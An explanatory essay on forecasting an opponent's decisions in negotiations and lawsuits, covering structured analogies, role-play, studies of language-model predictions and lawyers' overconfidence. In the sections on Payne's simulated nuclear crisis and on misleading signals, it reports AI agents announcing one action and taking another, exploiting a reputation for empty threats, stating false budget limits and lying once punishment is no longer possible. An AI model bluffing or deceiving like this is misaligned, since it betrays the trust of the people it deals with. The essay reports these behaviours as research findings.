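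A single analogy can also be persuasive. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments on 4,444 Americans. When a president justified a policy with a historical analogy, belief that he had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher than when he gave none. Other reasoned justifications worked about as well. An adviser who backs a forecast with one striking case should therefore expect the user to find the forecast more convincing, whether or not the case is relevant.

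May had found in earlier work that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that comes to mind. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, he and Neustadt wanted officials to list what they knew, what was unclear and what they presumed, and to write down the similarities and differences whenever someone offered an analogy. Bundy did much of this for the French war in his memo, so officials can use the exercise to dismiss an unwelcome precedent as easily as to test one. It is safer to collect several cases before judging any of them.

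### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, turned this idea into a procedure with five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations, ideally at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many past cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
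4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and notes which of the possible outcomes is closest to how it ended.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the highest-rated case.

The experts supply the cases, and a rule is used to turn them into a forecast, because Green and Armstrong believe that experts have useful information but are not good at combining it. They ask for many cases because they suspect that people otherwise stop at the first one that supports their view. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, it relied on Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable site and did not look for others. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes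 of crude oil.

In the settlement example, suppose the user's lawyer recalls four contract disputes, all invented here, in which the plaintiff demanded about half the claim.

| Past dispute | Main similarity | Main difference | Similarity (0–10) | Defendant's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm, late delivery | Director sent an angry email | Insurer paid for the defense | 4 | Refused |
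| Parts supplier, faulty goods | Similar evidence, paid its own lawyers | Smaller claim | 8 | Accepted |
| Builder, unfinished work | Similar claim and legal costs | Short of cash | 7 | Made a counter-offer |
| Freight company, lost cargo | Same court | Wanted to keep the plaintiff as a customer | 3 | Accepted |

The ratings should depend mainly on what each defendant stood to lose by refusing. A trial would have cost the software firm little in legal fees, so its refusal is weak evidence about a defendant that pays its own lawyers, even though the user, who has just received an angry email, will find that firm the most striking.

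Green and Armstrong's rule predicts that the defendant will accept, as the parts supplier did. A plaintiff choosing between demands needs a probability, however. Two of the four defendants accepted, and weighting by similarity also gives half: (8 + 3) / (4 + 8 + 7 + 3) = 11/22. Four cases are too few to replace the 40% base rate. If the adviser again treats the base rate as worth 20 cases and adds these four, it gets

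(20 × 0.40 + 2) / (20 + 4) = 10/24 ≈ 42%.

Even if all four defendants had refused, the result would be 33%, just above the 32.5% threshold for demanding 200,000. This calculation probably gives the four cases too much weight, since the cases the lawyer remembers are not a random sample. The adviser should also check that they are not among the 200 disputes used to calculate the base rate, to avoid counting them twice.

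The analogies are more useful for showing what the decision might depend on. Here they suggest finding out whether the defendant is insured, and the answer could change the forecast much more than the four outcomes did.

### How the procedure did on real conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a threatened strike by American football players and a standoff between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. They disguised the parties where necessary, kept each description to two pages and offered three to six possible outcomes. They excluded the answers of experts who recognized a conflict. Experts' forecasts from their own judgment were right 32% of the time and forecasts from structured analogies 46%, compared with 28% for random guessing.

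Green reports in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* that unaided experts were little better than novices and that the more experienced experts were no more accurate than the others. The number of cases an expert could recall mattered more. Forecasts based on a single analogy were right 38% of the time, compared with 56% when the expert offered two or more. If the expert also had direct experience of the closest case, accuracy reached 60%.

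That last figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and the procedure may not fully explain it. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and someone who has lived through several takeovers may know more about them. But experts who rated themselves as more experienced with similar conflicts gave less accurate forecasts, so knowledge of the field can't easily explain the whole difference.

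The fixed rule also did somewhat better than the experts' own predictions, which were right 42% of the time after they had worked through their analogies. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time and the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies, which were right 39% or 40% of the time. Counting or weighting cases, as in the example above, may therefore be no better than using the closest case when the aim is to pick one outcome.

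The case that an expert rates as most similar can still suggest the wrong outcome. One expert, with more than 20 years of experience in conflict management, considered a hostile bid by the telephone company Alltel for a smaller rival, CenturyTel. The expert rated a bank takeover 8 for similarity, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of facilities 3. The bank takeover implied that the bid would succeed at about the price offered. The expert predicted the same and saw almost no chance that more time would change the forecast. Alltel bought only CenturyTel's mobile telephone business, the outcome implied by the merger of facilities.

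### Game theorists and role players

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Bebchuk's model of settlement is an example. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, asked 23 game theory experts to predict the decisions in the same eight conflicts. He compared their forecasts with those from simulated interactions, in which students acted out the dispute as the parties and the decision they reached counted as the forecast. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends players somewhat similar to the people they represent, but Green used university students.

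The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, combining Green's results with those for structured analogies.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' sit-in for state support | 17 | 10 | 27 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay demand | 25 | 18 | 57 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 | 23 | 75 |
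| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 31 | 36 | 43 | 60 |
| Water of the Euphrates | 33 | 50 | 92 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists were right in 31% of their 101 forecasts, the same as students who gave an opinion. Simulated interactions, in which groups role-played the conflicts, were right in 62% of 105 forecasts. The role players' most common decision was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be, and they expected game theorists to do better, with median guesses of 50% for game theorists and 40% for role players.

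Green's study is better evidence about how well game theorists forecast than about how well game theory does, because he found no evidence that they built formal models, and they spent less than 40 minutes on most of their forecasts. A model would also have needed inputs that the descriptions may not have supplied. A plaintiff who uses Bebchuk's model, for example, still has to estimate how strong the defendant's case is. Green quotes the economist Robert Wilson as saying that game theory identifies what to take into account but does not give specific answers. An adviser can use it that way, for instance as a reminder that a defendant's refusal to settle is evidence about the strength of the defendant's case.

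### Imagining a role and acting it out

People often advise negotiators to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested this advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for chance. When groups of novices acted out the roles with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

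A likely explanation is that one person can't easily imagine a whole negotiation. To predict what the nurses' union will do, the forecaster has to imagine the employer's offer, the union's reply, and the employer's response. In a group, another person makes the offer, which may surprise the player representing the union. The number of people involved is a less likely explanation, since collaboration did not improve accuracy in the study of structured analogies.

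Telling an assistant to "think like the defendant" resembles role thinking, which was barely more accurate than guessing when people tried it. Having language models play both sides is closer to simulated interaction, but the results for that method come from students and don't show that it works with models.

Role-play can also produce a probability. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgment put the chance that the contract would be canceled at 12%, and role-play put it at 42%. The contract was canceled. Both methods had favored an agreement, so both would count as wrong, but role-play had the better Brier score, 0.34 against 0.77. Armstrong says a 42% risk would have justified steps to avoid a cancellation. This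 is a single case, though, and a forecaster who always exaggerated the risk of failure would also have scored well on it.

### How far to trust these results

Green and Armstrong ran nearly all of these studies themselves, and they favor role-play. Armstrong acknowledges that the researchers started with a hypothesis, and he called for someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work. He also reports that he feared reviewers would reject Green's first paper, so with the editor's permission he told Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a replication by skeptics would be stronger evidence than another study by the same pair. Litsiou, Polychronakis and colleagues (2022) have since compared judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects, which is a different task from predicting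 an opponent's decision.

The hundreds of forecasts cover only eight or nine conflicts. Role players predicted decisions better than game theorists in all eight of Green's conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by luck about once in 256 times. The result is fairly strong evidence that role-playing has an advantage in conflicts like these, but much weaker evidence of how large that advantage is elsewhere. Green's first study also included a situation in which the parties did not interact. Game theorists did better than role players there, and the later comparisons exclude it.

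The researchers also supplied the possible outcomes, which made the task easier than a live forecast. For six of the eight conflicts, they compiled the list after the conflict had ended. Someone advising on a current dispute has to write the list without knowing the outcome and may leave out what eventually happens. Even with hindsight, the lists were imperfect, since in three conflicts most of the people who rated the options thought none fully matched the actual decision.

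The finding that unaided experts forecast poorly has the best outside support. Green and Armstrong cite a 1999 study by Philip Tetlock in which 20 experts forecast the outcomes of foreign-policy conflicts no better than chance. The case for structured analogies is weaker, but the procedure takes little labour. Experts working alone took a median of 30 minutes, whereas Green's role-plays needed about five people for each forecast.

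### Showing the analogies to the user

An assistant that cites past cases should show several, with their outcomes, and include any that point the other way. In the settlement example it might write:

> I think there's about a 42% chance that they'll accept $200,000. In four similar disputes, two defendants accepted, including the one most like yours. Another made a counter-offer, and the fourth refused, but its insurer was paying for the defense. Do you know whether this defendant is insured?

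This shows the user which facts matter and lets them correct the assistant if it has misunderstood the case. A user who thinks the builder is the closest match can say why.

If all the cases point the same way, the assistant should search for an exception before treating them as a pattern. Language models learn from what people have written, and people have written far more about Munich than about concessions that quietly ended a dispute, so the first precedents a model produces may be the famous ones. The assistant should also check that each case happened and ended as described, since language models sometimes invent precedents.

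Similarity ratings may be more reliable if the rater doesn't yet know how the past case ended. Green and Armstrong's experts already knew the outcomes of their cases, which could have influenced their ratings. An assistant working from a law firm's closed files could have one program remove the result from each file and another rate the similarity. Nobody in these studies tried this, but a firm could easily test it on disputes that have already ended.

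## How well language models predict a particular counterpart

Language models can cheaply run the kind of exercise for which Green and Armstrong needed groups of students. There are three main ways to use a model to forecast one party's decision. The simplest is to give it the party's record and the current offer and ask for a probability. Another is to have it play the party and see what it decides. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), for example, prompts a model to act as a particular Supreme Court justice and produce the justice's next remark from the bench. The third is to have a statistical program calculate a probability from past offers and replies, using the language model only to turn the messages into numbers for the program.

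People forecast decisions in a dispute better when they acted it out than when they thought about it, but a model that plays a defendant may just say what a typical defendant would say. How far to trust any of these methods also depends on whom the model is predicting. Researchers have the most data on AI agents playing games, less on people playing games, and very little on people in real disputes.

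### Bargaining agents after a few games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tested how well a forecaster could predict whether an unfamiliar bargaining agent would accept the current offer, after watching the agent play up to 16 games. Students had built the 91 agents for a competition, using the same family of Google models but different instructions and rules. In one game, two agents divided a sum of money that lost value with each round of delay. In the other, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price.

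The table gives the results after 16 observed games. The score is the chance that an offer the agent accepted got a higher forecast than one it refused, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Dividing a sum | Haggling over a price |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model directly | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Statistical program using the offers and messages | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| The same program, plus a small language model's internal state | 0.83 | 0.85 |

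For the last method, a small language model read the game so far and predicted whether the agent would accept. The researchers discarded its answer and gave the statistical program the numbers the model had computed internally, which were more useful. Observing the agent in earlier games also helped a great deal. Without any earlier games to learn from, the best score for dividing a sum was only 0.67.

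Much of the statistical program's lead may come from its extra data. The program learned from up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other agents as well as from the target's own games, much as the earlier formula combined 200 similar disputes with one defendant's record. The model that answered directly saw only the target's games. That model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also far behind current ones.

The score is also limited because it measures only whether the forecasts are in the right order. A forecaster who gave 12% to every offer the agent accepted and 11% to every offer it refused would score a perfect 1, but those forecasts would be useless to a plaintiff who needs to know whether the chance is above 32.5%.

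Predicting the agent's next offer was harder. When the agents were dividing a sum, the directly prompted model typically did worse than always guessing the average offer. The best statistical program was typically off by about $473 on a $10,000 split. An insurer with thousands of closed files could build a program like this, but most users could not.

### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All three models now have newer successors. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose its own action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

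Payne scored the actions on a ladder where 0 meant returning to the starting position, 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant full nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

| Forecaster | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
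| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be. Payne's table isn't a clean ranking of the models, because each faced different opponents. It is also unclear how well the figures describe play under a deadline, because the table covers all 21 games, but Payne links the same errors in his text to the games without a deadline.

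The forecasts failed worst just before deadlines. In one game, Claude had a commanding lead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini predicted on turn 19 that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, because it had so often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, at 725 on the ladder, and a random accident built into the simulation raised it to 1,000.

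Gemini made a similar mistake in a third game. It predicted a nuclear threat, even though it had noted that GPT-5.2's habit of crying wolf might hide preparations for a real strike. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, at 950, and another accident turned that into full nuclear war. The accident accounts for part of the error in this game. In the other two, the forecaster was wrong about what GPT-5.2 would choose.

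GPT-5.2's record was a poor guide because its incentives had changed. Restraint did it little harm while there was always another turn, but on the last turns before a deadline, restraint meant certain defeat. In the terms used for the lawsuit, its fallback value had dropped sharply. Its average action was 78 in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one.

The reverse can happen in a settlement. A defendant that has refused three offers over a year may accept the fourth a week before trial, when its largest legal bills are about to arrive. An adviser should therefore check whether the counterpart made its past decisions under the same pressure it faces now. Payne's evidence comes from a few dramatic games between AI models, but it is consistent with the Harvard guide's view that alternatives matter more than personality.

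### Working out what the opponent thinks, and using it

A forecaster can fail because it misjudges the opponent or because it makes poor use of a correct judgment. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) separated the two using a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two possible moves. The seeker won when both players chose the same move, and otherwise the hider won. The opponents were algorithms, so the researchers knew exactly what each one predicted the other player would do and how likely it was to make each move.

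When GPT-5.4 relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, it chose the best reply in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers told it what the opponent expected, that rose to 96.3%. The 54 decisions came from only six matches, but GPT-5.4 was also poor at inferring the opponent's expectations in a separate test with 24 matches. Its estimates in that test had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50%.

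A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a similar problem after the researchers trained it to forecast the opponent's moves. Its squared error was 0.012 when it knew what type of opponent it faced and 0.052 when it had only the history of moves. Training it on examples that sometimes left out the opponent's type reduced the history-only error by about a third.

An adviser should therefore ask the user for direct evidence of what the counterpart believes before trying to infer it from the counterpart's replies. For example, the defendant's lawyer may have said in a meeting what they think the claim is worth, and the user may not have thought to mention it.

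Xie and colleagues also show that winning is weak evidence of good forecasting. In their game, every forecast between 51% and 99% leads to the same move. In the settlement example, an adviser who says 35% and one who says 60% would both recommend demanding $200,000, so a good result would not show whose forecast was more accurate.

Even accurate information about the other side may not lead to good bargaining. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of what the other wanted. Models given the list described the other side's priorities fairly accurately in their reasoning, as expected.

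But it did not help them get better deals. Cosentino and colleagues scored each agreement from 0, for a result no better than walking away, to 1, for an ideal one. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. With 100 negotiations in each condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably is not. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%.

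The sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return. The final price depended far more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring the models to name a concession and a demand before each offer did not make the agreements more efficient. When both sides were informed, it also raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

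An assistant could make the same mistake with a defendant. It might correctly predict that the defendant would accept $150,000 more readily, and then recommend that amount for that reason. Calculating the expected value of each demand, as in the earlier table, guards against this.

### People who bargain over several rounds

AI assistants may be too optimistic about how people behave once a negotiation is under way. Developers make an assistant by training a base model to continue text, then training it further to give answers that people approve of. Researchers call the result an aligned model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games, including bargaining and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The base model's probabilities tracked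 people's choices more closely in 213 of 235 usable comparisons.

The aligned models beat the base models on first-round decisions in the bargaining game, winning 61 of 93 comparisons, but they won only 4 of 86 from the second round on. They also did better on games that people played only once. The researchers attribute this to aligned models predicting the behavior that people endorse. This works for a first response, but over several rounds people bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. Base models still won about 95% of comparisons when the researchers changed the prompt to ask what a human would do or to describe a selfish player.

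All the models were open-weight (anyone can download them), so the leading commercial assistants may behave differently. Most of the players were also bargaining with a language model without knowing it. If the result carries over, an assistant's forecast of the reply to a first demand deserves more trust than its forecast after three rounds of angry letters.

### Simulating one individual

These forecasts were based on the course of the game, not on who the player was. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that person would. In an encouraging early study of such twins, a model given transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people matched their answers to a social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it.

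In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a digital twin of each participant from their answers to more than 500 questions, including ones about personality and economic preferences. They gave the participants and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article or apply for a job. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, scored 0.746. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

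The extra answers helped a little to tell people apart. The correlation between people's responses and their twins' was weak in both cases, at 0.20 with the full set of answers and 0.145 with demographics alone. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins behaved more rationally than the people they represented. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality scores, found that models often achieved a low average error by staying close to the population average. That is a sensible way to forecast, but an assistant that does it should not claim to understand this particular director.

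The kind of information a model has about a counterpart matters more than the amount. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model predicted how optimistic individual finance chiefs would be in a business survey. Its forecasts improved steadily as it received more of each person's past expectations, which were more useful than any other information it had. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) suggests that the difficulty is finding the past answers relevant to the new question, not collecting more of them. So a defendant's replies to ten earlier demands are probably more useful for predicting its next reply than a long profile of its director.

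### Judges, legislators and central bankers

Public officials leave long records of real decisions, so predicting those decisions is the nearest thing to a test on actual disputes. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten models how a Supreme Court justice would answer the main legal question in a case. The models saw a profile that scored the justice on 14 tendencies in legal philosophy, based on the justice's past opinions, but they did not see the justice's name.

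Each of the 110 cases appeared twice, once with the judge who wrote the majority opinion and once with the judge who wrote the dissent. The two judges had given opposite answers, so a model that ignored the profile would be right exactly half the time. On average the models were right 61.7% of the time, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 71.2%.

The models were right about 83% of the majority authors but only 41% of the dissenters. Without a profile, they had given the majority's answer 91% of the time. That answer may have reflected the models' assessment of the arguments or case outcomes in their training data. Either way, adding a profile often didn't change it. A model advising a plaintiff could make the same error by forecasting what a sensible defendant ought to do.

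Other tests produced higher scores, but on easier problems. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an older statistical model that predicted 83% of the justices' votes. It used the other eight justices' votes in the same case, which no litigant has beforehand, and ignored the content of the case. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had language models play individual members of the parliament. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), the models scored 0.793 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Members usually vote with their party group, so a model can get many votes right with little information about the individual member.

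The most impressive figure comes from *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which had models play the members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. The simulated members read economic reports, debated and voted. They matched the real decision 93.75% of the time at meetings in 2023 and 2024, probably 15 meetings out of 16. The models might already have known these past decisions. The Federal Reserve also tries to prepare markets for what it will do, so it is an unusually cooperative counterpart.

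### Misleading signals

A defendant, unlike a central bank, may gain by being misread. The easiest way to mislead a plaintiff is to state a false limit, such as "our board will never approve more than 150,000." *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining program that sends messages like this, citing constraints such as a budget ceiling.

A counterpart can also build up trust and then exploit it. In a game where a seller recommends products to a buyer over many rounds, the same program is mostly honest early on and lies only as much as the buyer's trust allows. It stops being honest when too few rounds remain for the buyer to punish it, so a forecaster who relied on its track record would trust it most just before it cheated.

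In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time while the stakes were low. Once the conflict turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 identified the pattern but attributed it to poor self-control, and did not consider that it might be deliberate.

GPT-5.2's last-minute attack shows that a reputation can mislead even when the final signal is honest. It announced a serious escalation on turn 18 but did much less, then announced a nuclear campaign on turn 19 and chose to carry it out. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for empty threats. The reasoning he quotes is about the deadline, so GPT-5.2 may not have planned to exploit its reputation, but Gemini's forecast was still wrong.

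Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and does not bind the speaker. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests are close enough, and that a speaker can become credible by behaving reliably. Classical theory predicts that cheap talk carries no information when the sides' interests conflict. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) notes that people often give such messages too much weight even when they know the sender's incentives.

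The likelihood ratio from the angry-email example shows how much to discount a statement. Suppose the defendant's lawyer writes that the company will never pay more than 150,000 dollars. Defendants who would refuse 200,000 often say this, but so do defendants who would accept it, since it might bring the demand down. If 80% of the first group and 70% of the second say it, the chance of acceptance falls from 40% only to

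(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.28 / 0.76 ≈ 37%.

A lawyer who says "never" is still slightly more likely to represent a company that will refuse, so discounting the statement does not mean believing the opposite. If the lawyer names no limit, the forecast rises to 50% on the same figures.

An action that would be expensive for a bluffer deserves more weight. Suppose the company has paid a large nonrefundable fee to a trial team, and that half of companies that go on to refuse do this, but only a fifth of those that go on to accept. The forecast of acceptance then falls to 0.08 / 0.38, or 21%, and the adviser should recalculate the chances for all three demands. These percentages are invented, like those for the angry email, but an adviser can ask of any signal how often a counterpart that was going to accept would have sent it anyway.

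Detail may be one sign that a message is hard to fake. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the messages that people sent each other in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. Statistical programs then predicted from the messages whether a player would gain territory, and were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. Discussion of specific moves was the most useful feature for these predictions. The researchers suggest that such discussion is hard to fake because it takes thought and reveals the sender's plans. But a careful liar can also supply details, and the study measured whether players gained territory, not whether they kept their word.

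A counterpart's past honesty is the best guide to its honesty now when it had as much to gain from lying then. If a supplier was truthful about delivery dates on twenty small orders, that is only weak evidence that it will be truthful when competing for a contract worth ten times as much, especially if it doesn't expect to deal with the buyer again.

The user can sometimes ask the defendant to back up a statement in a way that makes bluffing riskier. If the defendant says it can't afford 200,000 dollars, the user's lawyer can ask for a sworn statement of its finances. If it says it would pay 150,000, the lawyer can ask for a written offer that the user can accept by a fixed date. The assistant should update its forecast based on the defendant's response, including a refusal, though honest companies also have reasons to keep their accounts private.

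## Users' overconfidence and what a forecast does to it

A counterpart may mislead the adviser on purpose, but the user usually does it by accident. Someone asking about their own lawsuit tells the story as they remember it, attaches the documents they happen to have and expects to win. The adviser doesn't hear from the defendant, so it starts with only one side's evidence.

A user's overconfidence can distort the forecast of what the defendant will do. It can also keep the user from benefiting from an accurate forecast, because the user compares every offer with what they expect to get at trial. Even if the adviser correctly predicts that the defendant will pay $180,000, the user could still turn the money down.

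### Two readings of one file

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people overrate their own side even when both sides have the same information. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the setup. One participant played a motorcyclist suing for 100,000 dollars, and another played the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had the same pages. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a judge who had read the file had awarded, with a bonus for coming within 5,000 dollars. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid 5,000 dollars in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they did not settle, the judge's award of 30,560 dollars applied.

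*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice the defendants'. The experimenters had assigned the roles at random, so the plaintiffs had no better reason for optimism than the defendants. Psychologists call this self-serving bias, a tendency to judge what is fair or likely in one's own favor. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in court.

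Stubborn people might both guess high and refuse to compromise, so that link alone doesn't prove that the bias prevents settlement. To test this, the researchers told some pairs their roles only after the pairs had read the file and made their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, and reports a similar bias in real pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

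The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements among pairs who learned their roles first. But the difference was much smaller than in the original, and one of their analyses favored the hypothesis of no effect.

Users can't forget which side they are on, but they can ask a colleague who doesn't know to read the file and give an estimate.

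### Asking for the weaknesses

Babcock and colleagues told participants about the bias, and it made no difference. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. General warnings about overconfidence from an assistant will probably have just as little effect.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues ran the motorcycle case with 98 business students in 49 pairs. They told 23 of the pairs that disputants often overlook such weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge, and asked them to list their own. The plaintiff's and defendant's guesses about the judge's award differed by an average of 4,676 dollars in these pairs and 21,783 dollars in the others. Only one of the 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26, and legal costs were half as high. But the experiment was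 small, and some students may have worked out what the researchers hoped to see.

A similar request failed with practicing lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to estimate their chance of achieving a minimum goal in a real case. Before estimating, 212 of them were asked to give reasons why they might fail, though 18 declined to name any. Both groups gave an average estimate of 64.3%, and neither was better calibrated overall.

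The lawyers had probably already considered the obvious weaknesses, whereas the students had only just read the file. Many lawyers also named something outside the case, such as an unpredictable jury, which they could easily admit without thinking less of their evidence. If that explains the difference, the question will work best when the user first brings a dispute to the assistant and hasn't yet settled on a view. Asking later is still useful because the answer may include facts that the user left out of the folder. For example, if the user remembers approving the late delivery by phone, the assistant's estimate will change even if the user remains just as confident.

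### How well lawyers forecast their own cases

A user may already have a lawyer's estimate, which deserves some weight. In Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study, lawyers each chose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. On average, they put their chances of achieving their goal for the case at 64%, and 57% of them achieved it or did better.

That average error is modest, but the most and least confident lawyers made larger ones. According to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, lawyers who were 86% to 100% confident achieved their goals only 70% of the time. Lawyers who gave themselves a 45% chance or less estimated 27% on average, but 48% of them succeeded. Estimates between 46% and 65% were about right. So if the user reports that their lawyer is 90% sure, an adviser with no other information should assume a chance nearer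 70%, and if the lawyer is very pessimistic, the adviser should raise the estimate.

In civil cases, most of the overconfidence was on the plaintiffs' side. Plaintiffs' lawyers put their chance of achieving their goals at 65% on average, and they achieved them 52% of the time. Defense lawyers were equally confident and succeeded 63% of the time. The lawyers set these goals themselves, so achieving them is not quite the same as winning. Many cases also dropped out of the study, mainly because courts postponed the trials.

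Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as those with fewer. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, note that earlier research found the same overconfidence in students who take on a lawyer's role, so neither training nor practice seems to remove it.

One reason may be that lawyers don't track how their predictions turn out. In the follow-up interviews, some said they had achieved their goal when their original answer showed they hadn't. Of the 208 who fell short, two-thirds were somewhat or very pleased with the result. It may be sensible to be pleased with a result you can't change, but a lawyer who remembers a missed goal as a success can't learn from it. A written forecast with a fixed rule for judging the outcome would prevent that mistake.

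### Refusing 180,000 dollars

In the settlement example, suppose the defendant offers 180,000 dollars and the user believes that they have a 70% chance of winning. To this user, a trial appears to be worth

0.70 × 400,000 − 60,000 = 220,000 dollars,

so they refuse. At the true chance of 45%, the trial is worth 120,000, and refusing costs the user 60,000 dollars on average.

The user's overconfidence is harmful here only because it changes the decision. Trial is worth exactly 180,000 dollars if the chance of winning is 60%, so a user who believed the chance was 55% would accept the offer and lose nothing by being wrong. The adviser therefore doesn't need to convince the user that the chance is as low as 45%.

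The offer is some evidence about the case, because in Bebchuk's model defendants who expect to lose are willing to pay more. An offer of 180,000 may therefore be a reason to raise the 45% estimate a little, but refusing would make sense only if the estimate rose above 60%.

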